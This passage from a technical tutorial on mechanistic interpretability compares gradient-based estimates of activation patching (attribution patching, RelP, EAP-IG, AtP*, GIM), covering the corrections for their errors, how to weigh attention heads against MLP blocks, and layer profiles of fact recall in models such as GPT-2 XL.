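Relevance propagation corrects both by changing the backward pass:

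| Operation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the scale it divides by as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Activation function, such as *x*Φ(*x*) in an MLP block | Treat the factor Φ(*x*) as a constant |
| Product of two activations | Halve the gradient to each |

The changed backward pass yields a propagation coefficient ρ for each node, and the score is:

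$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{cf}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \rho_n$$

The forward passes stay the same, so RelP needs no more computation than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the apple sentence. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

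The rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so nothing flows back through the queries and keys. An S-inhibition head therefore gets no credit for changing where a name mover head attends, even though this is its main contribution to the answer.

| Method | What multiplies the activation difference | Forward passes per pair | Backward passes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Gradient at the node | 2 | 1 |
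| Edge attribution patching | Gradient at the receiving component's input | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | The same gradient, averaged over blended prompts | 6 | 5 |
| RelP | Propagation coefficient | 2 | 1 |

The choice of variant changes which nodes look important. Li and Subramani scored the heads and MLP blocks of several models with both EAP-IG and RelP. On the same example, the rank correlation between the methods' scores averaged only 0.36. Of the components that either method selected for a given task, 23% were selected by both. At least one of the methods must therefore rank many components differently from exact patching, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

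### Averaging over prompts

Each pair of prompts gives every node its own score, and there are two simple ways to average them. One can keep the signs, so that positive and negative scores offset each other, or average the absolute values. Three invented heads show the difference:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
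| Head B | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Head C | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.75 |

Patching head A lowers the logit difference, so its clean activation supports the right answer. Head B works against the right answer, as a negative name mover does. The absolute average gives both heads the same score. Head C has the largest absolute average but a signed average of zero, perhaps because it favours one particular name whether or not that name is right.

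Kramár and colleagues average absolute values because they found that such cancellation happens often. They measure it with a ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i I_i(n)\right|}{\sum_i \left|I_i(n)\right|}$$

where *i* runs over the prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 for heads A and B and 1 for head C. Cancellation is especially risky with estimates, since small errors in the individual scores can turn a modest average into one near zero.

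The signs of the scores are still worth keeping. When Syed and colleagues plotted signed scores for GPT-2 small, the scores were mostly negative for connections from name movers and mostly positive for connections from negative name movers, which matches what these heads do. Scores for connections from S-inhibition and duplicate-token heads were centred on zero, so averaging the signed scores over a group of these connections would make the group look unimportant.

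To build a circuit, Hanna and colleagues select connections by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. Selecting only connections that support the right answer would give a circuit that performs the task better, but would leave out parts that the model uses, such as the negative name movers.

Li and Subramani count how often each node scores highly instead of averaging its scores. They take the highest-scoring nodes on each example, say the top 10%, and keep those that make the cut on at least half of the 1,000 examples. An enormous score on one example therefore counts only once, but a node that falls just below the cut-off on every example is excluded.

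A researcher can save every score with its sign and compare these summaries afterwards, rather than choosing one in advance. Scores for 234 components at 15 positions on 1,000 pairs come to 3.5 million numbers, or about 14 megabytes at four bytes each.

### Screening first, then patching

Since the scores are estimates, Nanda suggests using them to decide which nodes to patch exactly. Kramár and colleagues rank all nodes by the absolute value of the estimate, then apply activation patching to them in that order, a step they call verification.

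In Gemma 2 2B, with 15 positions and 1,000 pairs, the screening step takes 3,000 passes and ranks 3,510 nodes. Patching the top 50 nodes on every pair takes another 50,000 passes. The two steps together take about 1.5% as many passes as the exact sweep, and they give measured effects instead of estimates for the top 50. If the lowest-ranked of the 50 still have large measured effects, the researcher should continue down the list.

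Kramár and colleagues also screened nodes without gradients, by patching random sets containing 1% or 3% of the nodes and comparing the average effect of sets that included a given node with that of sets that didn't. This works if the effects of different nodes are roughly additive. In their tests, attribution patching found the most important nodes with less total compute, but they recommend random sets for averaging over many prompts when the nodes are too large for gradients to be reliable.

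Syed and colleagues combine edge attribution patching, their method for scoring connections, with an older algorithm called ACDC (automated circuit discovery). ACDC patches connections one at a time and discards those that barely affect the metric. This is slow on a whole model, so they first used edge attribution patching to remove the weakest connections. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the combination matched a circuit found by hand better than edge attribution patching alone.

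Verification catches overestimated nodes, because patching them shows that their exact effects are small, but it misses underestimated nodes that rank too low on the list to be patched. Kramár and colleagues compare screening methods by the total compute, measured in forward passes, needed to estimate every node's effect and then work down the list until they have patched the nodes with the largest true effects. Underestimating an important node increases this total because the node comes late in the list.

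## Finding and correcting wrong scores

Attribution patching can miss a large effect if the metric is nearly flat at the clean activation. This happens when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position.

Suppose that a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of sigmoid(*g*). Here *g* is the gap between the attention score of "Mary" (the query-key product that enters the softmax) and the combined score of the other tokens. In this invented example the metric is 4 times the weight, and patching the head's query closes the gap:

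| | Gap | Weight on "Mary" | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 6 | 0.9975 | 3.99 |
| Patched run | 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

The exact effect is −1.99, but the metric's slope at a gap of 6 is only 0.0099. Multiplying that slope by the change of −6 gives an estimate of −0.059, which is about 34 times too small, so the query would rank among the irrelevant nodes. Adding the second-order Taylor term, which accounts for how the slope is changing at that point, brings the estimate to only −0.236. The slope and its rate of change at 6 indicate little about the steep stretch near 0.

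Recomputing the softmax corrects the estimate. The weight on "Mary" changes by 0.5 − 0.9975 = −0.4975, and the metric changes by 4 for each unit of weight, so the new estimate is −1.99, which is exact here because the metric is linear in the weight.

### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues call this failure attention saturation. In Pythia 12B, many of the nodes that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patching changed the attention weights a great deal. Their repair computes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. For queries, it works as follows:

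1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save each head's queries.
2. Run the clean prompt, save the keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to find the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
3. Combine the counterfactual queries with the clean keys and recompute the softmax.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the products.

For the query at position *t*, this gives:

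$$\hat{I}_Q = \sum_{s \le t}\big(A^{\text{patched}}_{t,s} - A^{\text{clean}}_{t,s}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{t,s}}$$

Keys take more work, because the head compares each key with the queries at its own position and every later one. Recomputing all those attention patterns separately for each key takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that when only one key changes, the other tokens keep their proportions to each other. If the key's attention score changes by *d*, its new weight is

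$$A' = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\frac{A}{1-A} + d\right)$$

and the other weights shrink or grow together to fill the remainder. The cost then grows only with the square of the length. Repairing all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The repair covers only the softmax that comes directly after the patched node. For example, it corrects the score of a name mover's query but not the score of an S-inhibition head's output. That output reaches the query from an earlier layer, so its score still relies on the gradient through the name mover's softmax.

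### Effects that cancel

If a node's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, a small error in one of them can make the estimated total almost vanish. Here is an invented node whose direct effect the gradient estimates correctly and whose indirect effect it overstates by 5%:

| | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | +2.0 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| Estimated | +2.0 | −1.995 | +0.005 |

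The estimated total is 20 times too small. To catch such nodes, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every indirect path through the layer, as if its output stayed at the clean value. Each node thus gets one estimate per layer, and GradDrop combines their absolute values:

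$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_{\text{without }\ell}(n)\big|$$

The divisor is *L* − 1 because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero. If the invented node is in a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 2.0, and dropping any of the ten others leaves 0.005. The combined score is then 2.05 / 11 = 0.19. This is nearly twice the true effect, but the score is meant to rank the node high enough for someone to patch it exactly.

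GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the passes reuse intermediate results. It greatly improved the ranks of a few badly underestimated neurons in Pythia 12B. For the three largest corrections, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the cancellation explanation, since a direct effect several times the total must be mostly cancelled by indirect effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

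AtP\* combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so averaging over many pairs removes much of the problem. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for scoring attention nodes and ordinary attribution patching for scoring neurons.

### The second-order correction

AtP\* targets two known failures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead correct the estimate for curvature anywhere between the node and the output. Writing *δ* for the counterfactual activation minus the clean one, the error of attribution patching is:

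$$I(n) - \hat{I}(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the node's activation, and Φ is the remainder. The correction adds the first term to the estimate. For an activation with 768 entries, the Hessian has 589,824, but the term can be calculated without computing them all. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and *δ* gives the vector *Hδ*, known as a Hessian-vector product, and another dot product with *δ* completes the term.

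The remainder Φ can be large when the patch moves the activation a long way, as in the opening example. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path into *K* equal steps and compute a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each. Their bound on the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*². In the opening example, five steps give −1.95, close to the exact −1.99.

Their main test measures the error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

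| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, apple-sentence task | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, apple-sentence task | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia 410M, apple-sentence task | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual prompts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual prompts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

In Pythia 410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual prompts, even five steps left most of the error. For Gemma 2 2B, averaging the gradient along each head's own path gave almost the same figure, 40.57%. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer. Their agreement on a value so far from the exact effect suggests that much of this error does not come from curvature.

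Zhang and Wang also write that one step reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%. That range matches a different measure in their appendix, the median relative error over all heads and prompts. In GPT-2 small, this median fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Most heads have little effect on any given answer, so the median mostly reflects the error on unimportant heads. On the five most important heads, one step reduced the error by 4–62% in twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and task.

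Correcting a node's score also takes more computation than patching the node exactly. Five correction steps take five forward and ten backward passes, while exact patching takes one forward pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both on the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 9B in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took about 169 seconds per layer. Patching all 14,336 neurons in a layer exactly, in batches, took between 53 and 125 seconds.

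Second-order terms can save compute only if one Hessian-vector product serves many nodes, which is how Zhang and Wang explain the method's low cost. They compute one product for all nodes and read off each node's share:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

This sum includes the interactions between node *i* and every other node. Patching node *i* alone involves only the term with *H*<sub>ii</sub>, so the approximation includes interactions that are not part of the exact effect.

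### Flagging unreliable estimates

Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the reliability score, although high values mean that the estimate is *un*reliable:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta\right|}{|\hat{I}(n)|}$$

They suggest flagging nodes above a threshold such as 0.3. The opening example scores 0.177 / 0.059, or about 3. A real case is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, part of the circuit for the apple-sentence task:

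| | Effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With one second-order step | 0.404 | 12 |

This head's reliability score is 1.32, so the threshold flags it. But the head was an exception. Attribution patching had already placed 19 of the true top 20 heads in its own top 20.

Zhang and Wang tested how well the threshold finds estimates that are off by more than 50%, using heads and neurons in Pythia 410M. It caught 89% of them, but it flagged 40% of all nodes, and only 36% of the flagged nodes were that far off. In a group of 100 nodes, it would catch about 14 of the 16 bad estimates and flag 26 other nodes. The threshold worked much better when they excluded the quarter of nodes with the smallest effects.

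The reliability score can also miss errors, as the opening example shows when run backwards. At a gap of 0, the metric's slope is 1 and its second derivative is exactly zero. Moving the gap to 6 therefore gives an estimate of +6, about three times the exact effect of +1.99, yet the reliability score is 0. Exact patching will expose this error because the node is overestimated.

Computing the score requires the second-order term, which also gives the one-step correction. The score is mainly useful for choosing which nodes to patch exactly, especially those that rank too low to be patched otherwise.

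### Correcting many estimates from a few exact ones

Exact patching normally improves only the scores of the patched nodes. In their October 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues also use the same measurements to correct the scores of other nodes. Their method, GUIDED-AP, relies on the fact that the errors of many nodes tend to have the same sign on a single prompt.

For each layer, the researchers allow 256 exact measurements, each made by patching one neuron. They sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide the ranking into eight equal groups and patch eight neurons from each. They then add the median error of these 64 estimates to every estimate they don't check by patching. They use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest remaining estimates.

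Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few errors are very large. If five measured errors are −0.40, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.01, the median is −0.02 but the mean is −0.09, and using the mean would overcorrect nearly every neuron.

On Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDED-AP with using the same running time to patch only the nodes with the largest estimates. GUIDED-AP's average error was 17.4% lower on the apple-sentence task, 26.2% lower on factual prompts and 19.9% lower on subject-verb agreement. The errors were already small. In a subset of 30 apple-sentence prompts, the summed error was 1.47% of the summed effects with attribution patching, 1.29% after patching the largest estimates and 0.95% with GUIDED-AP. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. GUIDED-AP is therefore more useful for measuring effects accurately across a whole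 layer than for finding a handful of important nodes.

Measuring the wrong nodes can make the errors larger. Nodes with large estimates don't have typical errors, so when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It nearly doubled on the apple-sentence task.

A second version learns each attention head's usual error from 50 earlier prompts and corrects the head's average effect on later ones. It reduced the error of those averages by 75–79% on factual prompts but raised it by 52% on the apple-sentence task in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers had again chosen heads with large estimates to measure, and they attribute the increase to that choice. Even where the correction helped, they project that it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute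 it uses, so for a study of 100 prompts, patching more nodes exactly is the better use of compute.

### Scoring nodes one at a time or together

So far, a wrong score has meant one that differs from the exact effect of patching a single node. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this effect can itself be misleading. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens with identical value vectors. Removing one token's attention score moves all the weight to the other token, so the head's output changes only if both scores are removed. The exact effect of each score alone is zero, and the gradient is correctly zero too, even though the head depends on the pair. The paper calls this attention self-repair and reports finding it in every input examined.

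Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), aims to estimate the joint effect. In the backward pass, it treats layer normalisation and products as RelP does, and it also recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. If the two tokens have weights of 49.5% each and an unrelated token has 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the unrelated token's weight to about 7%. The gradient then reflects the difference between the pair and the unrelated token, instead of almost vanishing. Unlike RelP, GIM lets the gradient flow through the attention weights, so an S-inhibition head still gets credit for changing where a name mover attends.

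Edin and colleagues used GIM to score connections on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. One of the benchmark's measures builds circuits of different sizes from the scores and averages how much of the model's performance they retain. This average can exceed 1 because selecting connections by signed score leaves out those that work against the right answer. Across eleven combinations of model and task, the mean was 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG.

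It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting self-repair. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn while scoring input tokens, a test that takes less compute. Removing the temperature change usually made little difference, but removing either of the others often made the scores much less faithful.

Zhang and Wang got very different results for GIM when they scored individual heads. It was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 small on the apple-sentence task, it raised the error on the top five heads from 18.07% to 54.71%. In a comparison on Pythia 410M in their appendix, GIM reduced the error for heads by 40.9%, but that figure appears to be the median over all heads again.

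The order reverses on the circuit benchmark. The first three columns here are from Zhang and Wang, and the last is from Edin and colleagues. The two papers' figures for edge attribution patching agree closely, except on the science questions.

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | Five second-order steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, apple-sentence task | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
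| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, apple-sentence task | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B, apple-sentence task | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

The two results are compatible because any credit for joint effects counts as an error in a test against single-head patching, while the benchmark removes many connections at once, so joint effects matter. GIM is therefore a reasonable way to choose the members of a circuit but a poor way to report how much one head matters. Edin and colleagues write that the right estimate depends on the causal question. They also acknowledge that GIM assumes every change affects all the interacting attention scores together, which may be false for some inputs and models.

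### A short checking routine

1. On a few prompt pairs, patch about 64 nodes exactly, drawn evenly from the whole ranking. Comparing the results with the estimates shows how large the errors are and whether they share a sign.
2. If queries or keys are among the nodes, recompute their attention weights. For a single prompt pair, consider adding GradDrop.
3. Patch the highest-ranked nodes exactly, along with any that the reliability score flags, and replace their estimates with the measured effects.
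4. Put a limit on what the ranking missed. Kramár and colleagues apply their random-subset patching to the remaining nodes. If effects roughly add up, a statistical test then gives an upper bound, at 99% confidence for example, on the largest effect among those nodes.
5. Patch nodes that may duplicate each other as a group, since their separate scores can understate their importance.

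## Deciding between attention and MLP, and between layers

A ranked list of nodes does not show whether attention or the MLP blocks contribute more to a computation. To find out, a researcher has to combine many head scores into one figure and compare it with a figure for the MLP blocks. Different ways of combining the scores can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose one layer has three heads that matter and one MLP block. In this invented example, a score is the amount by which the logit difference falls when the node takes its counterfactual value, so a positive score means that the node supports the right answer:

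| Node | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Head B | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Head C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| MLP block | +1.0 | +0.9 |

Suppose also that patching all three heads at once lowers the logit difference by 1.5. There are then four ways to compare attention with the MLP block:

| Procedure | Attention | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| Add the head scores, keeping their signs | 0.9 | 1.0 |
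| Add the absolute head scores | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Patch the whole attention sublayer at once | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Add the direct effects | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The MLP block comes out slightly ahead, well behind, somewhat behind or far ahead.

### Adding scores and patching heads together

Adding signed scores assumes that the effects of separate heads add up. Heimersheim and Nanda write that most patching effects add up when the metric is a logit difference, so the net total is a fair first approximation. But the net total of 0.9 doesn't show that heads A and B contribute 1.4 and head C cancels 0.5 of it, so it is better to report the positive and negative totals separately. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that someone who finds half of the supporting heads and none of the opposing ones can seem to have explained the whole behaviour.

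The absolute total reasonably counts head C's opposition as part of the work, but it depends on how finely the model is divided. If the MLP block consists of two groups of neurons scoring +3.0 and −2.0, listing them separately raises its absolute total from 1.0 to 5.0 without changing the model. Small errors also accumulate, so an error of 0.02 per node can add 2.9 to the absolute total for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but only 0.24 to the total for its 12 MLP blocks.

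Patching a whole attention sublayer (all the heads of one layer) gives a score comparable to an MLP block's, because both patches replace one vector at each position. In the example, the sublayer's effect is larger than the net total because heads A and B partly duplicate each other. MLP blocks can also partly duplicate each other, as the last eleven blocks of GPT-2 small seem to in the apple-sentence task.

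This comparison needs exact patching. Under attribution patching, the head scores in a layer add up to the sublayer's score by construction, so the estimate cannot reveal duplication among the heads. Its errors also vary by component type. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with RelP on eight models, RelP's advantage was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. An apparent difference between attention and MLP blocks may therefore come from errors in the estimate. Exact patching of GPT-2 small's 12 attention sublayers and 12 MLP blocks takes only 24 runs per pair of prompts.

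### Work that attention does through MLP blocks

In the example, the MLP block has the larger direct effect because head A acts mostly through later components. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for this arrangement in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models. They selected late MLP neurons whose output weights align with a single token, so that an active neuron raises that token's logit. For each neuron, they collected the prompts that activated it most, then looked for heads whose output had a large component along the neuron's input weights.

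One head activated the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". For the "number" neuron, one head activated it in rankings ("debuted at number one") and another in identification numbers ("passport number"). In these cases, the neuron promotes the word only after a head has responded to a suitable context. Direct logit attribution assigns the resulting increase in the word's logit to the MLP block.

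It is unclear how common such clear cases are. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use the description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, and guessing would score about 0.5.

Patching all the attention heads at the final "to" can't measure how much attention contributes overall, because the effect is always 100% of the gap between the two prompts, whatever the model's weights. Both prompts have the same token at that position, so the residual stream there starts out identical. If every head there takes its counterfactual output, every MLP block there receives its counterfactual input, and the model gives its counterfactual answer.

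A more informative test is to patch one attention sublayer while holding the MLP block in the same layer at its clean output. If the fall of 1.5 in the example shrinks to 0.7, then 0.8 of it depended on how that block responded to the heads. That 0.8 requires both attention and the MLP block, so assigning it to one or the other is a matter of definition.

### A model that classifies elliptic curves

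*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) gives a real case where direct contributions strongly favour an MLP block. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. When the coefficients are rational, the curve has finitely many rational solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. Konda trained 50 small transformers to distinguish rank 0 from rank 1 using 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. For most primes *p*, the trace reflects how many solutions the curve has modulo *p*. The models had two layers of four heads each and classified about 99% of curves correctly.

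Konda decomposed the difference between the two output logits into direct contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks. On average, the MLP block in layer 1, the last layer, contributed 3.2 times as much in absolute terms as the MLP block in layer 0, and 7.5 times as much as an individual head. All the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

The figure of 7.5 compares the whole layer-1 block with one average head. Eight heads of that size would add up to 8/7.5, or about 1.07, times the block, so the absolute totals for attention and the block would be about equal. Attention's share of the variance can be much lower because contributions that stay the same from curve to curve add no variance, and contributions from different heads can offset each other.

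These models also need attention, because they classify each curve from an extra token, CLS, whose embedding is the same for every curve. An MLP block takes input only from its own position, so all the information about the curve that reaches the last block at CLS has come through attention heads.

Konda's findings about the MLP block fit this split between the heads and the block. A simple classifier could separate the ranks almost perfectly using 20 of the block's 512 neurons. For three of the five neurons that best detected rank 0, the input was close to a weighted sum of the traces at prime positions. The weights closely matched those of the Mestre–Nagao sum, a formula that number theorists use to estimate rank. Each neuron's activation function then acts as a threshold on the sum. Although the heads' direct contributions are small, the heads must have gathered the terms of the sum before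 this step.

Large direct weights were also misleading within the block. None of the ten neurons with the largest weights on the output were among the 100 that best distinguished the ranks.

### One MLP block per layer, many heads

Another way to compare attention heads with MLP blocks is to count how many of each a circuit contains. Li and Subramani did this for circuits built from the highest-scoring 10% of components on each example. With EAP-IG scores, MLP blocks averaged 93.5% of the components in circuits from Gemma 2 2B and 98.5% in those from its instruction-tuned version.

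These percentages depend heavily on circuit size, because Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, few enough for nearly all of them to be MLP blocks. The top 30% is 71 components, so at least 45 of them, or 63%, must be heads. For the apple-sentence task, the composition changes as follows:

| Share of components selected per example | EAP-IG, heads / MLP blocks | RelP, heads / MLP blocks |
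|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| 5% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| 10% | 5% / 95% | 81% / 19% |
| 20% | 42% / 58% | 81% / 19% |
| 30% | 63% / 37% | 85% / 15% |

Under EAP-IG, the MLP share of the selection falls from 95% at the 10% size to 37% at the 30% size, even though the average number of MLP blocks selected per example rises from 22.2 to 25.6. The share of each component type that the method selects is more informative. At the 10% size, it selects 85% of the MLP blocks and less than 1% of the heads.

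The methods still disagree after correcting for the number of components. On the same model and task, EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks in small circuits, while RelP selects mostly attention heads.

The two methods also disagree more widely. The rank correlation between their scores averages 0.36, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 in the two Gemma models and from 0.39 to 0.61 in the two Llama models. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Both methods select mostly components from later layers, but EAP-IG selects more from early layers.

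Some of this probably comes from what the methods measure. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it misses a component's effect on where later heads attend. Li and Subramani also calculated RelP's coefficients on the counterfactual prompt, which corresponds to restoring clean values, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients between the two prompts. For a claim about attention versus MLP blocks, exact patching is better than either estimate. Patching every attention sublayer and MLP block in Gemma 2 2B takes 52 runs per prompt pair.

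### Reading a layer profile

A layer profile shows how an effect changes with depth. Patching the residual stream after each layer shows whether the information that determines the answer has reached a position by that layer. Patching one component at a time shows which components helped write that information.

The apple sentence shows why these profiles can peak in different places. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers they steer are in layers 9 and 10. If the counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", patching at the final "to" might give these invented results, as percentages of the gap between the two prompts:

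| Layer | Residual stream after the layer | Attention sublayer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 45% | 45% |
| 8 | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | 100% | 70% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% |

The effect of patching the residual stream reaches 100% after layer 8, before any name mover has copied a name, because the patch changes which name the later heads attend to. The effect of patching an attention sublayer is largest at layer 9, where heads write the name, although layers 7 and 8 have already determined which name they write. The four non-zero effects in the last column add up to 200% because each patch interrupts the same chain of steps.

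The layers where a residual-stream profile rises are more informative than its maximum. Even a steep rise shows only that information reached this position. The model may have computed it earlier at another position, as when the duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". Patching the stream at all fourteen positions turns the rest of the run into the counterfactual run, so the result is 100% at every layer and can't be used to tell layers apart.

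In Konda's elliptic-curve models, patching the residual stream at layer 0 had small effects at many positions, the largest being 3.4% of the gap. At layer 1, only the CLS position had an effect, which fits the idea that the attention heads had gathered the information there. But if Konda patched the stream after the last layer, no other position could have had an effect, because the classifier reads only CLS.

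Some peaks have little to do with the task. In their study of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP block strongly affects the model's output on any task. Comparing the profile with one from an unrelated task would reveal such a peak.

### Where do models recall facts?

The best-known attempt to locate a computation by layer is from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, that recall facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. They then restored clean activations and measured how much of that probability came back.

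At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention outputs at their noisy values instead. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

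The peak partly depends on using noise. When Zhang and Nanda instead swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the clear MLP peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

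The peak also depends on restoring several neighbouring MLP blocks together, as Meng and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda found a more pronounced peak with this method than when they restored blocks one at a time and added up the effects. Restoring blocks together is the better test if their effects depend on one another, but it cannot show which block in the group matters.

An average profile can also hide variation between facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual facts don't show the pattern.

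Other models give different answers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models with three procedures, all at the last token of the subject's name. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, restoring clean activations pointed to attention in the early layers. They then restored the residual stream while holding selected attention or MLP outputs at their noisy values, choosing the layers where each type's effect was most concentrated. This reduced the benefit of restoration by the following amounts:

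| Outputs held at noisy values | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70% | 89% | 84% |
| Attention | 31% | 11% | 8% |

By this test, the MLP blocks mattered far more in all three models, including Qwen. In the third procedure, Choe and colleagues set outputs to zero across five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were still related to the subject. Early attention again mattered in Qwen by this measure.

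They trust this last result more because, they argue, information can bypass a blocked attention layer by other routes, which would explain why blocking attention had little effect in the second test. But setting five layers to zero removes everything those layers contribute, including what the model needs to process the name at all. Results also differed within the Llama family. In the same zeroing test, early attention mattered most in Llama 3.2 3B, whereas early MLP blocks did in Llama 3.1 8B.

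### Editing a fact doesn't show where it was stored

Meng and colleagues supported their proposal with ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as saying that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to show that the facts were stored in the edited block.

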